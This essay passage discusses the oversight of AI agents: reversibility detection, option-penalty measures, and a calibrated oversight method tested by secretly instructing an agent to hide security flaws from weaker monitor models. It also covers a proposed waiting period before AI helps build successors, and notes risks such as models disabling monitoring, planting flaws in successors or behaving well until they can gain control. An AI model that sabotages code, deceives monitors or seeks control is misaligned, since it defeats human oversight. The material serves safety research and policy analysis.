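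AI agents are often easier to try out in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Within a month the business had lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Improved models with better oversight tools did much better there, but when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These trials revealed problems and cost little, though the *Journal* trial shows that success in one office doesn't guarantee success in another.

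### Recognising a step that cannot be undone

An overseer who wants to focus on a plan's irreversible steps has to find them first, which can be much easier than judging the whole plan. A councillor who cannot tell whether a proposed dam is wise can still see that nobody will restore the valley once it is flooded.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for AI systems to learn which changes can be reversed without labelled examples. The method shows a model two events from the same run in random order and trains it to predict which came first. If the model does no better than chance, the change probably happens in both directions. If it is almost always right, the change probably goes only one way. For example, a model would quickly learn that a whole vase comes before a broken one. The method is useful because agents usually lack the knowledge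 of physics needed to work out what they can reverse, as Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes.

The order of events is only a rough guide to irreversible harm. It would flag the reading on a water meter, which always rises but harms nobody. It can also miss harmful changes that happen slowly. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that the method applies one threshold to every situation and compares events within a fixed, short window. Two surveys of the reservoir taken a week apart would look the same in either order, although the silt never leaves.

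A permanent trap can also look stable. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give the example of an object that has fallen off a table and lies out of a robot's reach. Each moment looks like the one before, so the order of events doesn't distinguish this object from one resting safely on the table. They instead test whether there is a way back. Their program saves the state of a simulation, tries to recover from it, and then restores the saved state. The council could have its software tested like this, by letting an agent change a copy of the billing system and then try to undo the change, but it can't test changes to the valley this way because the valley can't be copied.

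Shaik and Venkataraman used these tests to train a safety system that takes over when the chance of recovery looks too low. In a simple navigation task with a small trap, the system cut the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. With a larger trap, it cut the share from 85% to 21%, but the agent no longer reached its goal.

In another task, a robot arm had to control a cube that was already sliding towards the edge of a table. Given one case that would end in a fall and one that wouldn't, the detector picked out the one that would up to 99.6% of the time. Yet in the hardest version the cube fell in 95% of runs with or without the safety system, because the arm couldn't reach around to stop it. A warning is useful only if it comes while somebody can still act on it, and a council that learns about the silt after filling the reservoir has learned too late.

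They also asked a general-purpose AI model to judge from camera images whether a situation was recoverable, and it did hardly better than chance. But a simple classifier that used the model's internal signals was highly accurate. So an overseer who only asks an AI system "Can we undo this?" may get a poor answer even though the system has the relevant information. The classifiers didn't carry over to very different tasks, however.

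### Charging a plan for the options it removes

An overseer may want a number instead of a yes or no. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two earlier measures. Relative reachability penalises an action for making desirable states of the world harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation looks at how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Its penalty is

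Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|,

where Q_i is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a in situation s, and a₀ is a cautious alternative such as doing nothing.

Suppose the goals are farming in the valley, protecting its woodland and storing water. The city's ability to achieve them, scored out of 10, would be 8, 7 and 5 without the dam and 1, 0 and 9 with it. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 7 + 7 + 4 = 18. The gain in storage counts because the measure is meant to detect large changes of any kind, including an agent's gain in power. A trial of new water prices in one district might have a penalty of 1.

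Someone can calculate this penalty without deciding whether the dam is a good idea, but they have to predict what the city could still do afterwards, so the penalty can miss a hidden loss too. If nobody knows that the dam will dry up the village's wells, the penalty won't include that loss.

### Adjusting caution to results

The size of the penalty also has to be right. If it is too small, it stops nothing, and if it is too large, the agent never does anything useful. Overman and Bayati developed Calibrated Collective Oversight to set it automatically. The method needs several inputs at each decision:

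- a list of possible actions, with the agent's own score U for each
- a cautious baseline action, which the method assumes does no harm
- scores for every action from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models
- a report afterwards of how bad the result was, from 0 to 1

The penalty Δ adds up how differently the overseers score an action and the baseline. The overseers don't have to agree on what is best, or understand the agent's plan. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

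U − λΔ,

where λ sets how cautious it is. If a thorough piece of work has a U of 1 and a penalty of 1, and the baseline has a U of 0.25, the system picks the thorough work when λ is 0.5 but the baseline when λ is 0.8.

After each result, the method changes λ by

η(loss − α),

where α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a complete failure raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless result lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless results to cancel one failure, and one failure in 20 is 5%.

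Overman and Bayati proved that after n decisions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1)/n.

Here λ₀ is the starting level of caution, λ̄ is a level at which the system always chooses the baseline, and D is the longest delay, counted in decisions, before a result arrives. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations, but only if the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline.

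The formula's bound grows with the delay. With λ̄ = 0.75, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the average loss after 300 decisions can exceed the target by at most 1.2 percentage points if results arrive at once. For the works department, whose results arrive 104 plans later, the excess could be up to 36 points. Reducing that bound to about one point would take 10,000 plans, or more than 190 years at one a week. For a single choice of dam site, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

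The main experiment used 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and the quickest was the baseline. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing it with four random files from the project.

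| | Sabotaged solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the quickest solution** | 0% | 12.0% |
| **Target of 5%** | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| **Target of 20%** | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| **No oversight** | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, even though the overseers were weaker than the agent and had no advance information about what flaws to expect. But the 5% target greatly reduced performance, with the system recovering only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points between always choosing the quickest solution and having no oversight. In a text-based adventure game, by contrast, a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with no loss of reward.

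In the software experiment, the method also received feedback after every choice on whether it had accepted a sabotaged solution, because the researchers had planted the flaws. A city would learn of a flaw only when somebody discovered it, and the one in OpenBSD stayed hidden for 27 years. The method counts an unreported failure as a success and becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true results are often scarce, and that a method that controls an average isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

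### When there is no safe way to wait

Some actions can't be undone, even by software. An agent that damages the billing system can restore yesterday's copy, but if it publishes the addresses of households in debt, it can't reverse the disclosure. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on AI agents up to August 2026. They found that the evidence that agents can now act in more places was much stronger than the evidence that anyone can reliably check their work or recover from their mistakes. Where researchers have evaluated recovery at all, they have mostly done so in settings they can reset.

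Small, reversible steps can also add up to harm, as the houses on the flood plain did.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. While the city studies the river, its wells may draw so much groundwater that the ground compacts and permanently loses some of its capacity to store water. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where acting early commits money that can't be recovered, but delay allows irreversible warming. Suppose that waiting carries a 10% chance of 300 million euros of damage that an early start on the dam would prevent. That costs 30 million on average, which reduces the expected gain from waiting from 35 million to 5 million, and the city should build now. The same risk would also make "do nothing" a poor baseline for Calibrated Collective Oversight, since the guarantee holds only if the baseline is harmless.

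### A wait before AI helps to build its successor

AI developers face a similar choice about how soon to use a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a stronger one without people understanding the result.

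Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of its own as an experiment. The company can still use the new model for safety and security work during those days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay freed people to work on security, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

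Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects the proposed law to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports the idea but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The two estimates come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement adds little confidence.

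Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case one wait per generation would total 84 days.

Competition helps explain why a company would choose 14 days after recommending 60. According to Amodei, as summarised by Parekh, American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or six to twelve months ahead of China. If only one company waits 90 days, it could lose its lead after one or two models. If a less careful company then overtakes it, the harm may happen anyway. A law would remove this problem among American companies, but not between countries. Lifland therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, while *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*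 (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions.

Waiting also delays benefits, and some people never receive them as a result. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a complete pause partly because of what AI could do for medicine.

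### What would show within 90 days

Ninety days is long enough to find many kinds of failure, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If they gave it a million varied tasks and it never tried to disable its monitoring, they could be fairly confident that it would try in fewer than three in a million such tasks. Security holes, cheating on tests and common kinds of deception would probably show up in that time if the tests were good enough to trigger them.

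Ninety days would not be long enough to reveal harms that take years to appear. If the model's code is hard to maintain, or its research relies on a false assumption, the 90th day would look much like the first. A model that behaves well until it has a real chance to gain control might also behave well for all 90 days.

Some failures could appear only in the work that the wait postpones. If a model would secretly plant a flaw in its successor, developers might not find out until it helped build one. This is Fisher and Hanemann's dependent learning, and here too a small trial may be enough. Developers could have the model work on a small, unreleased successor and check it for flaws, if the law allowed such trials as safety research. The trial would be less informative if the model could tell that the successor didn't matter.

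The wait has option value only if somebody can act on the findings. Amodei's proposal partly provides for this, since the agency could extend the period and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. If companies could always go ahead on day 90 whatever the tests found, the wait would still give them time to repair faults, but it wouldn't protect anyone from faults the companies couldn't repair.
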